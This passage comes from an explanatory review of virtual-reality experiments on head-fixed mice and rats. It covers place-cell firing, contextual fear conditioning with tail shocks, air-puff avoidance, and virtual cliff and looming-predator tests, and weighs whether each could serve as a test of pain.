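Head-fixed mice on a virtual track have place cells. With their headset, Isaacson and colleagues classed 19 percent of the recorded cells as place cells, close to the 15 to 20 percent reported with projectors. Both figures come from virtual reality, but in 2013 two groups published direct comparisons with real tracks, and their results look contradictory. *How vision and movement combine in the hippocampal place code* reports normal place-cell firing in head-fixed mice on a virtual track, even though their balance organs gave no signals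 of motion. Vision alone was enough to keep 25 percent of the place cells firing at their locations. In *Multisensory Control of Hippocampal Spatiotemporal Selectivity*, Ravassard, Kees and colleagues recorded from six rats on a real track 2.2 metres long and on a virtual copy with nearly identical pictures on the distant walls. Less than half as many cells were active on the virtual track.

Two years later, *Impaired spatial selectivity and intact phase precession in two-dimensional virtual reality* (Aghajan, Acharya and Moore, 2015) found a much larger loss when harnessed rats wandered over a virtual platform 2 metres across.

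| What the researchers measured | Source | Real | Virtual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cells active on a straight track | Ravassard and colleagues | 45.5% | 20.4% |
| Average width of a place field | Ravassard and colleagues | 44.3 cm | 55.8 cm |
| Spatial information on a straight track | Ravassard and colleagues | 1.58 bits | 1.23 bits |
| Spatial information while wandering on a platform | Aghajan and colleagues | 1.35 bits | 0.33 bits |
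| Peak firing rate while wandering | Aghajan and colleagues | 9.9 per second | 3.2 per second |
| Spatial information on repeated routes over the platform | Aghajan and colleagues | not applicable | 1.11 bits |

Thurley considers the mismatch between sight and balance the likely cause. Aghajan and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because of the result in the last row of the table. When rewards appeared at two or three fixed points in turn, the rats repeatedly ran the same routes, and spatial information rose to nearly its real-world level, even though the harness was the same and the balance signals were just as poor. They propose that place cells need the same views to occur repeatedly with the same movements. Fixed routes and corridors provide this repetition, but random wandering in a harness doesn't.

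Rigs that let the animal turn its body also restore place-cell firing in open arenas. Aronov and Tank built one for rats, and Chen and colleagues found clear place fields in mice that could turn, though the fields were 1.44 times as large as in a real arena. These animals could feel themselves turn, but not move forward. Aghajan and colleagues offer another explanation. An animal that turns its body also turns relative to the real room, and may orient itself by the room's sounds and smells. Chen and colleagues tested for this by rotating the virtual scene and the mouse's entry point by 180 degrees. The firing of 134 of 141 place cells rotated with the scene, so the real room had little effect on where the cells fired.

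An animal with poor place-cell firing may still be able to find its way. The rats in Cushman and colleagues' virtual water maze found the hidden zone, even though they used the same kind of harness and similar distant pictures as the rats whose cells fired almost anywhere. Aghajan and colleagues suggest that a large enough group of cells may together encode the animal's location even when each cell is a poor guide to it. Weak place fields in a virtual arena don't show that an animal's memory is missing, but they are a reason to test that memory before relying on it.

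The more troubling result for a pain test may be the one Ravassard and colleagues found in cells that fired in both running directions, which made up about two fifths of the active cells. Suppose such a cell fires 60 centimetres from the left end of the track as the rat runs right. On the real track, it tended to fire at the same spot on the way back, 160 centimetres into the return run. On the virtual track, it tended to fire 60 centimetres into the return run, near the opposite end, so it was following distance run rather than position. If a rat's memory works the same way, a shock at that spot might teach it to fear the point 60 centimetres into any run rather than the place itself. An experimenter couldn't tell the difference in a one-way corridor, but could by letting the animal run in both directions and noting where it hesitates on the way back.

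The scenery also affects the results. Ravassard and colleagues deliberately limited the visual cues to distant walls. Bourboulou, Marti and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic control of hippocampal spatial coding resolution by local visual cues*, placed virtual objects along parts of a track and found more place cells near them, with smaller and more stable fields. Such differences in scenery might help explain why results differ between laboratories. Casali, Shipley and colleagues (2019), in *Entorhinal Neurons Exhibit Cue Locking in Rodent VR*, had mice run along tracks with regularly repeated cues while recording from the entorhinal cortex, which supplies the hippocampus with much of its spatial input. Most of the cells that fired at even intervals, and so seemed to measure distance, were responding to each repetition of the cue. A mouse shocked beside a striped panel might likewise come to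 fear every striped panel in the corridor.

### Reward locations that move

Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025), in *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, found that when a mouse learns where water comes, its hippocampus records both that location and the approach to water wherever the water is. Eleven head-fixed mice ran along a 4.5-metre virtual track with an unmarked 50-centimetre reward zone, and on certain days the researchers moved the zone after the first 30 laps. The mice searched for a while and then began licking just ahead of the new zone, usually within the same session.

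When the reward zone moved within the same corridor, 21.4 percent of place cells kept firing at the same point on the track. Another 16.3 percent, averaged over all the moves, shifted to keep firing at the same distance before or after the reward, in some cases well over half a metre from it. The share of cells that shifted this way grew with experience, from 13.7 percent at the first move to 19.4 percent at the last. These cells were probably not just tracking the distance run since the last reward, because the mice also passed through a grey zone of unpredictable length between laps, and for about 93 percent of the cells the distance run there did not predict variations in firing on the next lap.

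As in the simpler corridor tasks, the mice could have found the zone by landmarks or by distance from the start of the lap. But the quick relearning shows that they were not following a fixed habit, and the two groups of cells suggest that a mouse can remember both a location and its relation to an important event. If punishment works like reward in this respect, a mouse might slow down or hesitate well before the punished zone, and an experimenter who measured only the time spent inside the zone would then miss part of the reaction.

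Mice also have to be paying attention. Pettit, Yuan and Harvey (2022), in *Hippocampal place codes are gated by behavioral engagement*, found that the place code broke down extensively when mice stopped engaging with a virtual task, even while they kept running through the same corridor. This matters especially in a pain test, because punishment may make a mouse give up on the task. If its place code then breaks down, the mouse may no longer distinguish the punished stretch from the safe one, and strong punishment could produce less avoidance than weak punishment.

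### Stress from the head clamp

Head-fixed mice begin such tests under some stress. *Stress and behavioral correlates in the head-fixed method* (Juczewski, Koussa and colleagues, 2020) compared eight mice clamped by the head for two hours a day on 25 consecutive days with eight that spent the time in their cages. The clamped mice stood in a light floating container, which allows a more natural posture than a ball, and saw no virtual scene. After the first session, their blood contained 210.9 nanograms per millilitre of corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rodents, compared with 24.2 in the other mice.

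Corticosterone fell to 69 percent of its day-1 level by day 5, 53 percent by day 10 and 35 percent by day 25. The fall was first statistically significant on day 10. In a smaller preliminary experiment, the hormone had risen to about four times its starting level after an hour in the clamp and was still nearly that high after two. The clamped mice also lost a little weight in the first days and stayed a few percent lighter than the others to the end. In the four days after the last session, however, they behaved much like the others in standard tests of anxiety and despair and built equally good nests. The main difference was in how much they drank, which complicates experiments that reward mice with water.

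Isaacson and colleagues gave their mice at least five days on the treadmill before the experiment, and other laboratories have similar routines. If stress falls at the same rate on a ball as in the floating container, mice on such a schedule are still noticeably stressed when training begins. Their running may not reveal this stress, because *Delay eyeblink conditioning performance and brain-wide c-Fos expression* cites experiments in which stressed mice ran faster on a wheel and others in which they ran less. It also cites evidence that females get used to running forward in a head clamp within two days, while males can take up to four. A short habituation period could therefore produce a false difference between the sexes.

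Stress from the clamp could hide pain. A mouse that is miserable everywhere in the corridor may find the punished stretch only slightly worse, and severe stress can itself dull pain. Stress could also be mistaken for pain if the researchers looked only at general signs such as lost weight, reduced drinking or a reluctance to run. It is much less likely to produce a false positive in a place test, because the clamp is equally tight throughout the corridor. If the experimenter assigned the punished stretch at random and the mice avoid that stretch in particular, the clamp is a poor explanation. Hormone measurements would help most when the mice show no avoidance, because they could indicate whether the session was stressful enough to obscure a difference between places.

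### The place memory a pain test needs

Most of the corridor experiments don't establish whether the mouse was using a landmark, but neither does an ordinary place-avoidance test. Pain researchers deliberately make the compartments of a test box look and feel different, so a rat can avoid the one with the striped wall without using a mental map. A virtual test can reasonably rely on the same kind of memory, in which the animal recognises a stretch of corridor by its appearance and remembers what happened there. Head-fixed mice can probably do this after a week or two of training, and the trained mice that depended on the green panels in Sato and colleagues' experiment were doing something very close to it.

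The experimenter has to rule out that the mouse is ignoring the scene and going by distance or time, because then the virtual surroundings contribute nothing to the result. Starting each lap from a different point would help, as would using two corridors with different scenery and punishing the mouse in only one. Remembering an unmarked spot in an open space is harder for the animal. It would be safer to test this in a rig that lets the animal turn, and only after the animal has found a hidden reward there. In either case, a mouse that has already learned where to find water in the corridor makes a better subject. If it later fails to avoid a punished stretch, the experimenter can be fairly confident that it was able to learn places in the corridor.

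## Fear of a virtual corridor after real tail shocks

Mice can also learn that a virtual corridor is dangerous. Experimenters usually teach rodents to fear a real place through contextual fear conditioning. They put the animal in a box, give it a few shocks through the floor and take it out. No tone or light signals the shocks, so the animal can connect them only with the context. The next day, they return the animal to the box without shocking it and measure how much of the time it freezes, as frightened mice and rats do.

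A laboratory at the University of Chicago has moved contextual fear conditioning into virtual reality. The fullest account is *A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality*, which Seetha Krishnan and colleagues published in 2025. Only the surroundings are artificial in their experiments. The mouse, its thirst and the electric current through its tail are real. The researchers initially use thirst to get the mouse to run, but they give it no water during the experiment itself.

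### Losing most of the mice before the first shock

Freezing is informative only if the animal would otherwise be moving, so Krishnan and colleagues needed mice that would run steadily for no reward. They trained the mice in stages and dropped those that failed.

Thirsty mice first learned to run along a 2-metre corridor for water, and about 60 percent of them reached the required speed of more than three laps a minute. The researchers then fitted each mouse with a "tail-coat", a patch of denim lined with conductive tape that snaps shut around the tail and connects to a shock generator. Some mice slowed down or refused to move, and about 20 percent never got back to three laps a minute. The next day the mice had to run with the coat on and without water, and about 40 percent dropped out. In the end, about 40 percent of the mice reached the experiment.

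These percentages are rough and aren't quite consistent. If each loss applied to the mice still remaining, only about 29 percent would have completed all the stages. An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *A thalamic-hippocampal CA1 signal for contextual fear memory suppression, extinction, and discrimination* (Ratigan, Krishnan and colleagues, 2023), gives exact counts. The experiment started with 79 male mice and kept 46. Twenty never reached the required speed, which was four laps a minute in that experiment, and another 13 failed when the coat went on and the water stopped.

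All these losses came before the first shock, and Krishnan and colleagues excluded no mice for their behaviour afterwards. The dropout therefore can't have created a difference between the shocked corridor and the safe one, but it does limit which mice the results apply to. Since it is sensible for a mouse to stop running when the water stops, the mice that carried on with a strange object on their tails may be unusually calm, or they may run mostly out of habit. Either trait could make them show less fear than an average mouse would. An emulation would copy one particular brain, and a mouse picked at random to supply it would more likely than not have failed this training.

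Nearly all the mice that qualified were male. Only four females completed the experiments, perhaps because the coat was too heavy for them. Ratigan and colleagues give its weight as 1.8 grams, and the females weighed around 16 grams after water restriction.

### Three versions of the experiment

In the familiar-corridor version, the mice had trained in the safe corridor and received shocks in a new one. Each of the 27 mice first spent 10 minutes in each corridor. Then, in the new corridor, it received 4 to 12 one-second shocks of 0.5 to 1.2 milliamps, a minute apart. The shocks came at unpredictable points along the track so that the mouse would connect them with the whole corridor. The mice sped up immediately after each shock.

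The next day the mice spent five minutes in each corridor, without the coat, shocks or water. A mouse counted as freezing whenever its speed was zero. Freezing averaged 23.5 percent in the shocked corridor and 17.5 percent in the familiar one. The corridors differed more clearly in the time mice took to finish the first lap, which was 41 seconds in the shocked corridor and 15 in the familiar one. Mice spent only about a quarter of that 41-second lap freezing, so most of the delay seems to have come from other behaviour. They also crept forward, hesitated and sometimes walked backwards.

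Of the 12 mice that received six shocks at 1 milliamp, 7 froze more in the shocked corridor, 3 froze more in the familiar one, and 2 froze about equally in both. Krishnan and colleagues point out that freely moving mice also vary in this way, but the variation means that a result from a single mouse, or a single emulation, would be weak evidence. Stronger shocks produced more fear. Raising the current from 0.6 to 1 milliamp, with six shocks in each case, increased both the freezing and the difference between corridors. The groups were small, but a measure of how bad the shocks were should behave like this.

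In the familiar-corridor version, the two corridors differed in more than the shocks, because one was new and the mouse used to get water in the other. Mice froze about equally in both before the shocks, so novelty alone did not make them freeze more. Even so, two equally new corridors would make a fairer comparison.

In the new-corridors version, 12 mice explored two unfamiliar corridors the day before conditioning and again on the day itself, then received six 1-milliamp shocks in one of them. The next day, their first lap took 26 seconds in the shocked corridor and 14 in the safe one, and they also froze more on the first lap in the shocked corridor. But over the whole five minutes, freezing and lap time barely differed between the two corridors.

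The researchers then ran a version with 20 mice in which they left the tail-coat on during the recall tests. They again used two new corridors and six shocks, but lowered the current to 0.6 milliamps and shortened the gaps between shocks to 20–26 seconds. This time, average freezing differed clearly between the corridors.

| | Familiar-corridor version | New-corridors version | Coat-on version |
|---|---|---|---|
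| Mice | 27 | 12 | 20 |
| Safe corridor | Training corridor | New | New |
| Current | 0.5–1.2 mA | 1 mA | 0.6 mA |
| Time between shocks | 1 minute | 1 minute | 20–26 seconds |
| Tail-coat during recall | Off | Off | On |
| First-lap freezing, shocked and safe | 25.1% and 15.9% | 16.1% and 11.0% | 19.7% and 13.6% |
| Average freezing, shocked and safe | 23.5% and 17.5% | 21.2% and 20.5% | 21.9% and 15.3% |
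| Effect size for average freezing | 0.80 | 0.09 | 1.23 |

The last row gives Cohen's *d*, a measure of how large a difference is compared with the ordinary variation between animals:

*d* = (average in shocked corridor − average in safe corridor) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the mice varied around their average within a corridor. Researchers conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large. The 0.80 figure comes from only the 12 mice in the familiar-corridor version that received six shocks at 1 milliamp, which makes it more comparable with the other figures.

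The difference between corridors was almost the same for the coat-on mice as for those 12 mice, 6.6 percentage points against 6.7. The coat-on mice had a larger effect size, 1.23, because they varied less, with a standard deviation of about 5.4 points instead of 8.5, so it doesn't show that they were more afraid. Their more consistent difference is easier to detect in a small group.

The evidence that the mice in the new-corridors version learned anything is mixed. A reviewer for the journal *eLife*, which published the paper, saw "no clear evidence of learning" in the average figures. But on the first lap, the mice froze more and took longer in the shocked corridor than in the safe one, which suggests they remembered the shocks. Krishnan and colleagues replied that the fear may have faded quickly because a mouse that has finished a lap has seen the whole corridor and received no shock. Fear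 would then have faded much faster than it does in freely moving mice, and this explanation doesn't show why fear lasted longer in the other two versions, where the laps worked the same way.

The mice may have had trouble telling the corridors apart, because the corridors looked different but the smells, sounds and feel of the treadmill stayed the same. The reviewer also suggested that exploring a corridor safely beforehand could make it harder for mice to connect it with shocks later. But the coat-on mice had the same extra day of exploration, so this can't be the whole explanation.

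### What the tail-coat may have contributed

Krishnan and colleagues left the coat on because earlier work with freely moving animals had shown that fear can weaken when part of the original context is missing. But the coat is a real object that presses on the part of the body that had been shocked, so the mice may have been mostly afraid of the coat, and the virtual corridor may have mattered little.

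The coat can't explain the difference between the corridors, however, because the mice wore it in both. Smell, sound and touch were also held constant, so the mice could have told the corridors apart only by the pictures. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of virtual surroundings than one in which the two contexts also smell different.

Ratigan and colleagues, who used the coat-on procedure, provide further evidence. On each recall day, after the mice had visited both corridors, the researchers left them on the treadmill for about five minutes with the screens dark. The mice apparently still wore their coats, yet they froze less than 5 percent of the time. If the coat alone had frightened them, they should have frozen in the dark too. The dark session always came last, so the fear had some time to fade, but it probably did not fade that much on the first day.

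The coat could still have acted as a reminder. A mouse that feels the coat may start to expect shocks, and then use the pictures to judge how likely they are. In the coat-on version, the mice froze slightly more in the safe corridor than they had before conditioning, which fits this idea. Fear of a virtual corridor might therefore need a physical reminder to last more than one lap.

The experiments can't settle this, because the researchers changed the current, the gaps between shocks and the coat together. A second *eLife* reviewer argued that the weaker current alone might explain the improvement, since strong shocks can make animals afraid of everything. Krishnan and colleagues responded with new data from the familiar-corridor version, in which the weaker current had made mice worse at telling the corridors apart. The current is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the coat or the shorter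 gaps could still account for the improvement. To separate those two, the researchers would need to test short and long gaps, each with and without the coat. They estimate that testing one such change in a group of mice takes three to four months.

### How quickly the fear faded and how far it spread

When an animal keeps returning to a feared place and nothing bad happens, its fear normally fades, a process called extinction. In the familiar-corridor version, first-lap freezing had returned to its pre-shock level by the second recall day. Average freezing fell on the second day, but rose on the third and was no longer clearly above its pre-shock level on the fourth. In the coat-on version, mice froze more in the shocked corridor than in the safe one for two days. By the third day the difference had gone, though average freezing in the shocked corridor was still slightly above its pre-shock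 level.

Fear also spread to the safe corridors. Mice in the familiar-corridor version froze more in their old training corridor on the fourth recall day than they had before the shocks. Seven control mice that went through the same procedure without shocks didn't show the same increase, so Krishnan and colleagues think the fear had generalised, rather than that the mice were losing interest in a place where they no longer got water. In the coat-on version, freezing in the safe corridor was slightly raised on all three recall days.

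Both changes would make a pain test less sensitive. If fear spreads, the difference between the corridors shrinks even though the mouse is no less afraid. If fear fades within a lap or two, an experimenter who looks only at a five-minute average may miss it, as would have happened with the new-corridors version.

Ratigan and colleagues report much larger effects from the coat-on procedure than Krishnan and colleagues do. On the first recall day, freezing was 32.7 percentage points above its pre-shock level in the shocked corridor and 8.7 points above it in the safe corridor. The corresponding increases in Krishnan and colleagues' version were about 10 and 3 points. Both papers describe 20 male mice and the same six shocks, so they may share some or all of their animals, and their results should not count as independent.

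Part of the difference may come from how the two papers calculate freezing. Krishnan and colleagues calculate a percentage for each lap and then average the laps, while Ratigan and colleagues report a percentage of time. Suppose a mouse takes 100 seconds over its first lap, standing still for 80 of them, and then runs ten 20-second laps without stopping. It has frozen for 27 percent of the five minutes, but its average per lap is 7 percent. Averaging by lap gives little weight to the long, hesitant laps on which a mouse shows the most fear.

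### Evidence from the hippocampus

Krishnan and colleagues also recorded from the hippocampus of eight mice in the familiar-corridor version. After the shocks, many place cells changed where along the track they fired, which neuroscientists call remapping. In the corridor where the mice were shocked, the place fields became narrower, and the researchers found more place cells than before. Remapping and narrower fields also occur in freely moving animals after fear conditioning, so the hippocampus seems to respond to a dangerous virtual corridor much as it does to a dangerous real box.

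The results only partly match those of an earlier experiment with freely moving rats, whose place cells fired more stably in the safe place. In the mice, place cells remapped about as much in the familiar corridor as in the shocked one. Krishnan and colleagues suspect that taking away the water disturbed the cells' map of the familiar corridor. They also waited a day between recordings, compared with an hour in the rat experiment. Because remapping occurred in both corridors, it can't serve as a marker of fear. The narrower fields are a better candidate, but the shocked corridor was also the new one, so the fields may have narrowed as the mice got to know it. The researchers did not test whether either change predicted how much a mouse froze.

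Ratigan and colleagues also altered the fear by giving nine mice a drug before the first recall test. The drug silenced a pathway to the hippocampus from the nucleus reuniens, a small region in the middle of the brain. These mice froze far more than untreated mice. Their freezing rose 58.5 points above its pre-shock level in the corridor where they had been shocked and 31 points in the safe one. In the shocked corridor, their average bout of freezing lasted 16.2 seconds instead of 5.9. They still ran normally when the screens were dark, so the drug had not impaired their movement.

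The drug was given a day after the shocks, so it can't have made them hurt more. Its effect was the opposite of that in Iqbal and colleagues' experiment, where silencing certain neurons before the final choice reduced avoidance. An emulation with a flaw in this one pathway might freeze about twice as much as a real mouse after an identical shock, and an experimenter who used freezing to measure pain would overestimate how much the shock hurt.

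### When a motionless mouse is afraid

A mouse on a treadmill may stand still because it is tired or has no reason to run. Morozov (2024), in a review of an early draft of Krishnan and colleagues' paper, objected to the word "freezing". The draft counted any speed below 1 centimetre a second as freezing, but in true freezing an animal makes no movement except breathing. Their behaviour might be closer to passive avoidance, in which an animal avoids places where it expects something bad. One *eLife* reviewer asked whether the mice had simply stopped working once the water was gone, and another wanted measurements of heart rate or muscle activity.

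Krishnan and colleagues responded by lowering the threshold from 1 centimetre a second to zero and reanalysing all their data. The main results held. They also added the seven control mice that received no shocks. These mice had lost their water too but did not freeze more over the following days. The researchers left measuring heart rate for future work.

The control mice are good evidence that the shocks caused the extra stillness. But neither they nor the new threshold can establish that it was freezing in the strict sense, because a mouse can sniff or turn its ears without moving the treadmill. Ratigan and colleagues' data are evidence against general listlessness, since their mice stopped more often or for longer in the corridor where they had been shocked but ran as fast as before between stops. A listless mouse would probably have run more slowly too.

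The distinction between freezing and passive avoidance matters less for a pain test than for research on fear circuits, because either response would mean that the corridor had become bad for the mouse. Lap time may even be a more useful measure than freezing, since it includes the creeping and backing away that a strict definition of freezing leaves out.

### Air puffs and suppressed licking

Two earlier experiments avoided the problem by measuring licking, since a thirsty mouse normally licks steadily at a spout but licks less when frightened. Lovett-Barron, Kaifosh and colleagues (2014), in *Dendritic Inhibition in the Hippocampus Supports Fear Learning*, chose this measure because they considered freezing a problematic sign of fear in head-fixed mice. They exposed 19 mice to two contexts for three minutes each on three consecutive days, and on the second day they blew puffs of air at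 the mice in one of them. On the third day, the mice licked less than before only in the context where they had received the puffs.

The contexts in that experiment were real sounds, lights, smells and textures around the treadmill, not virtual ones. When the researchers temporarily silenced either the hippocampus or the amygdala, a region central to fear, during the air puffs, the mice failed to learn. Freely moving animals need the same two regions to learn to fear a box, so clamping the head doesn't seem to change the kind of learning involved.

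A year later, Rajasethupathy, Sankaran and colleagues added virtual scenes in *Projections from neocortex mediate top-down control of memory retrieval*. One context had blue triangles on the screen and the other had pink stripes. The contexts also differed in smell, tones and the texture of the ball, which had the smooth or the sharp side of Velcro on it. Twelve mice received eight air puffs to the snout at random times during five minutes in one context, and they later licked less there. The researchers tested their memory on days 3 and 30. Since the mice could have told the contexts apart by smell or touch, the result doesn't show that the virtual scenes mattered.

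Krishnan and colleagues note that suppressed licking in freely moving animals results from freezing, so it may not be a separate sign of fear. It also requires water and punishment in the same context, which makes it hard to know whether the mouse has become more afraid or less interested in the water. An air puff is probably more startling than painful, so tail shocks are better suited to a test of pain. However, Krishnan and colleagues did not check whether a painkiller given during the shocks would reduce the later fear.

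### Fear without a way out

These mice had no control over the shocks, which came at random points whether they ran or stood still. Running to the end of the corridor only returned them to the start. Ratigan and colleagues found that freezing was spread evenly along the track, as the shocks had been. The mice had learned that one corridor was dangerous, but no part of it was safer than the rest.

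The recall test also gave the mouse no choice, because the experimenter decided which corridor it would see and for how long. A rat in the three-compartment box could walk out of the formalin compartment, whereas a mouse that stops in a virtual corridor remains in the place it fears. Its backward steps may have been attempts to leave, but the corridor had no exit.

These experiments therefore show conditioned fear of a virtual context, which is only part of what conditioned place avoidance requires. A mouse could recognise a corridor, remember the shocks and be afraid without knowing that running could take it somewhere safer. To test whether it knows this, an experimenter has to give the mouse a virtual place it can leave.

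## Punished zones, virtual cliffs and virtual predators

In *Moculus*, Judák, Dobos and colleagues (2024) punished head-fixed mice with real puffs of air in a virtual place that the mice could leave. Moculus is a headset that shows each eye a slightly different view, so the mouse can judge depth. Unlike mice in the tail-shock experiments, which could not avoid the shocks, these mice could stop the puffs by running, and those that ran quickly enough avoided them entirely.

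### Three and a half seconds to get out

The mouse ran on a treadmill along an endless virtual corridor with a neutral grey pattern on the walls. About every 20 seconds, the software moved it without warning into a zone with striped walls, where the angle of the stripes indicated which zone it was. In the punished zone, the mouse had 3.5 seconds to run out before the puffs began. The puffs then came every 0.8 seconds until it left. There were no puffs in the control zone, or in a second control zone that the researchers usually added after a few days. The mouse could not escape by standing still, because after 8 seconds without movement the software put it in the middle of a randomly chosen zone.

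During the first 10 minutes, the mice sped up towards the end of both the punished and the control zone, with no reliable difference between them. Between 30 and 40 minutes, they sped up more in both zones, but ran clearly faster in the punished one. This difference lasted over the following days. Judák and colleagues describe this as partial discrimination. The average speeds come from only five mice. Some of the mice had also trained on other visual tasks before, so mice with no training may need longer than 40 minutes.

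The researchers compared speeds in the 1.5 seconds before the first puff was due. A mouse that ran faster in that interval was reacting to what it expected, since nothing had yet touched it on that visit. These mice also had as much water as they wanted, so they can't have been reacting to the loss of a drink, as the animals in the tail-shock experiments may have been.

Activity in the visual cortex changed in a similar way. After half an hour of training, most recorded neurons became steadily more active towards the end of both zones. Over the next few days, this build-up disappeared in the control zone but remained in the punished one. In the example that Judák and colleagues analyse most closely, the build-up began 2.45 seconds before the mouse sped up. On some visits, though, the mouse ran before the build-up began, so it probably didn't always recognise the stripes in time.

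Mice learned the same task more slowly with ordinary monitors, but only three mice used monitors and six used the headset, so one slow learner could have made a large difference. Judák and colleagues also say that the headset makes learning more than 200 times faster. This figure depends partly on a water-reward task, in which they compare 20 minutes of training with the 4 to 6 days that mice needed in another laboratory. Four full days is 288 times as long as 20 minutes, so the calculation includes the time the mice spent in their cages. If the other laboratory's mice trained for an hour a day, learning was 12 to 18 times faster with the headset.

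### A pattern rather than a place

The punished zone consisted of striped sections that appeared at random positions in an endless corridor, so the mouse could learn to recognize it only by its appearance. That alone would not disqualify the experiment as a place test, because an animal in an ordinary test box can also rely on a zone's appearance. A more serious difference is that the mouse could not choose whether to enter the zone, although it could show that it wanted to leave.

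Psychologists call this arrangement signalled active avoidance. A warning comes on, and the animal can prevent the punishment by acting in time. The stripes were the warning, and a coloured light might have worked just as well.

The mice may not have been running to get out. *A contextual fear conditioning paradigm in head-fixed mice exploring virtual reality* reports that mice sped up after each tail shock, although running gained them nothing. Air puffs may also make mice run, and a pattern that predicts puffs may come to do the same. Experimenters can test for this by giving each mouse a partner that gets the same puffs at the same moments, whatever the partner does. If the partners also speed up at the stripes, the running is probably agitation rather than an attempt to leave. Judák and colleagues describe no such comparison.

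They also do not describe a session with the puffs switched off. Measuring speed before the first puff partly makes up for this, but a mouse that was too slow was still punished, so every visit could reinforce the avoidance. The result therefore counts as real-time avoidance with some anticipation, not as conditioned place avoidance.

A test in a real arena includes the missing step, a session with the punishment turned off. In *Phenotypic Differences between the Alzheimer's Disease-Related hAPP-J20 Model and Heterozygous Zbtb20 Knock-Out*, mice walked on a floor that turned once a minute inside a round enclosure 40 centimetres across. A danger zone covering one sixth of the circle stayed fixed relative to the room while the floor turned. A mouse that entered it got a brief shock every 1.5 seconds until it left. As in Moculus, a mouse that did nothing ended up in the danger zone, because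 the floor carried it there. But it could see the zone coming and walk the other way. A day after the last training session, the researchers put the mice back for five minutes with the current off. Researchers using Moculus could do the same by closing the air valve for a session.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published the standard two-chamber test for rodents in virtual reality, with two connected virtual rooms as the chambers. The tail-shock experiments used two virtual places, but the animals could not choose between them. Moculus gave the mice a way out but included no session without puffs. The closest head-fixed equivalent may be in *An open-source platform for head-fixed operant and consummatory behavior*, where the two halves of a wheel serve as the chambers and the mouse receives brain stimulation in one half. This test also measures real-time avoidance, and the mouse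 sees no virtual rooms.

The equipment for the full test exists. Some rigs let a clamped mouse turn around and explore an open virtual arena, and the tail-coat can deliver the shocks. Measuring which room the mouse prefers at the start may be harder, because the water it collected during training may already have given it a preference.

### A cliff with no drop

Experimenters can also simulate the danger itself, so that nothing unpleasant reaches the mouse's body. The standard cliff test for mice, which uses a real box, already relies on an illusion. *Closing the Critical Period Is Required for the Maturation of Binocular Integration* describes a clear plastic box placed half on a laboratory bench and half over the edge. A mouse on a small platform in the middle sees striped paper just beneath one side of the box and 85 centimetres below the other. Mice normally prefer the side that looks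 shallow, although the floor is equally solid on both. The researchers trim the whiskers half an hour beforehand so the mouse has to rely on its eyes.

Judák and colleagues put a cliff at the end of a virtual corridor, with an object such as a blue pyramid beyond the edge to make the depth easier to see. The mice had no previous habituation. With the headset, they slowed sharply at the edge, and some stopped or stepped backwards. With one or two monitors, they tended to run straight across, and some briefly sped up. In another experiment, the researchers varied the position of the cliff while keeping the wall the same length, and the mice still stopped only at the edge, which shows that they were not stopping after a learned distance.

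The researchers measured the reaction by comparing each mouse's average speed in the 2 seconds before it reached the edge and the 2 seconds after. If a mouse stopped for at least 2 seconds within sight of the edge, they treated the start of that stop as its arrival. Any long pause near the cliff, whatever its cause, counted as a complete halt. This exaggerates the reaction somewhat, but the researchers applied the same rule to the monitors, so it doesn't explain why the displays gave different results.

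The paper gives the significance of those differences inconsistently. According to the figure caption, *p* was 0.026 for the headset against two monitors and 0.0095 for the headset against one. The main text has the two values the other way round. The group sizes show that the caption is right. Judák and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the mice by score and asks how many of the possible ways of dividing the ranks between the groups would be at least as lopsided as the actual result:

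- With six headset mice and four single-monitor mice, there are 210 possible divisions, and 2/210 = 0.0095.
- With six scores on each side, as in the two-monitor comparison, there are 924, and 24/924 = 0.026.

The p-value of 2/210 is the lowest that groups of six and four can produce. It means that every headset mouse slowed down more than every single-monitor mouse. In the two-monitor comparison, the same six mice used both displays, so a paired test would have suited the data better than the Mann–Whitney test, which treats them as separate animals.

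### A dark shape overhead

Mice often freeze or run for cover when a dark shape grows quickly above them, as a diving bird would. The ordinary laboratory test already simulates the bird with an image on a screen. In *Neuroanatomical and behavioral characterization of corticotropin releasing factor-expressing lateral Habenula neurons*, mice walked freely in a plastic box with a shelter while a black disc on an overhead monitor grew from 2 to 20 centimetres across. Experiments that show such a disc to head-fixed mice therefore use a threat no more artificial than usual. They differ in restraining the mouse and, in some experiments, surrounding it with a virtual scene.

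The researchers in that experiment excluded mice that didn't react. This is reasonable for studying how frightened mice behave, but in a pain test the animals that don't react are part of the result.

Isaacson and colleagues showed a looming shape to mice that had never seen a head-fixed display. Nearly all the mice startled the first time they saw it in the headset, jumping or kicking with an arched back and a tucked tail, but none startled when it was shown with a projector. The groups were small, with six or seven mice at each showing on the headset and four or five on the projector. The study used only eight mice, so at least two must have seen the shape on both displays. The order could matter because the startle faded quickly with repetition, and a mouse that had got used to the shape in the headset might have ignored it on the projector.

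In another experiment, the researchers showed the shape 15 times to five mice in a version of the headset with cameras pointed at the eyes. The mice's pupils widened less and less, consistent with the fading startle. But the mice kept slowing down or walking backwards and shifting their gaze, with no clear decline. An experimenter who counted only startles would have concluded that the mice had stopped reacting.

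*Full field-of-view virtual reality goggles for mice*, by Pinke, Issa and colleagues, describes goggles that cover the whole visual field of each eye, including the area above the head. After at least a week of training, mice wearing the goggles were running along a virtual track for water when a black sphere appeared overhead and dived at them three times. All seven froze, four after running away, and they took an average of about 4 minutes to move again. In the minute after they started running again, they averaged 11.6 centimetres a second, compared with 26.7 in the minute before the attack.

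Mice on the same track, but surrounded by five monitors, showed no reaction. No monitor hung above them, however, so they saw only the sphere's shadow on the virtual ground. The comparison shows that the shadow alone was not frightening, but not that a monitor can't present a frightening sphere. The goggle screens were also about ten times as bright per unit area as the monitors, and the experimenters knew which display each mouse was using.

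Pinke and colleagues also estimated each mouse's position from the firing of its place cells. While the mice were frozen, the estimate was sometimes far from their true position. It placed one mouse, which had stopped near the start of the track, more than a metre ahead, where the sphere had struck. It placed another in the tunnel at the end. Pinke and colleagues suggest that the mice may have been going over the attack or thinking of somewhere safe. If so, a mouse might learn to avoid a virtual place after a purely virtual attack. But the reported speeds are averages over time, so they don't show whether the mice later hesitated in the part of the track where the sphere had appeared.

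### A tube to hide in

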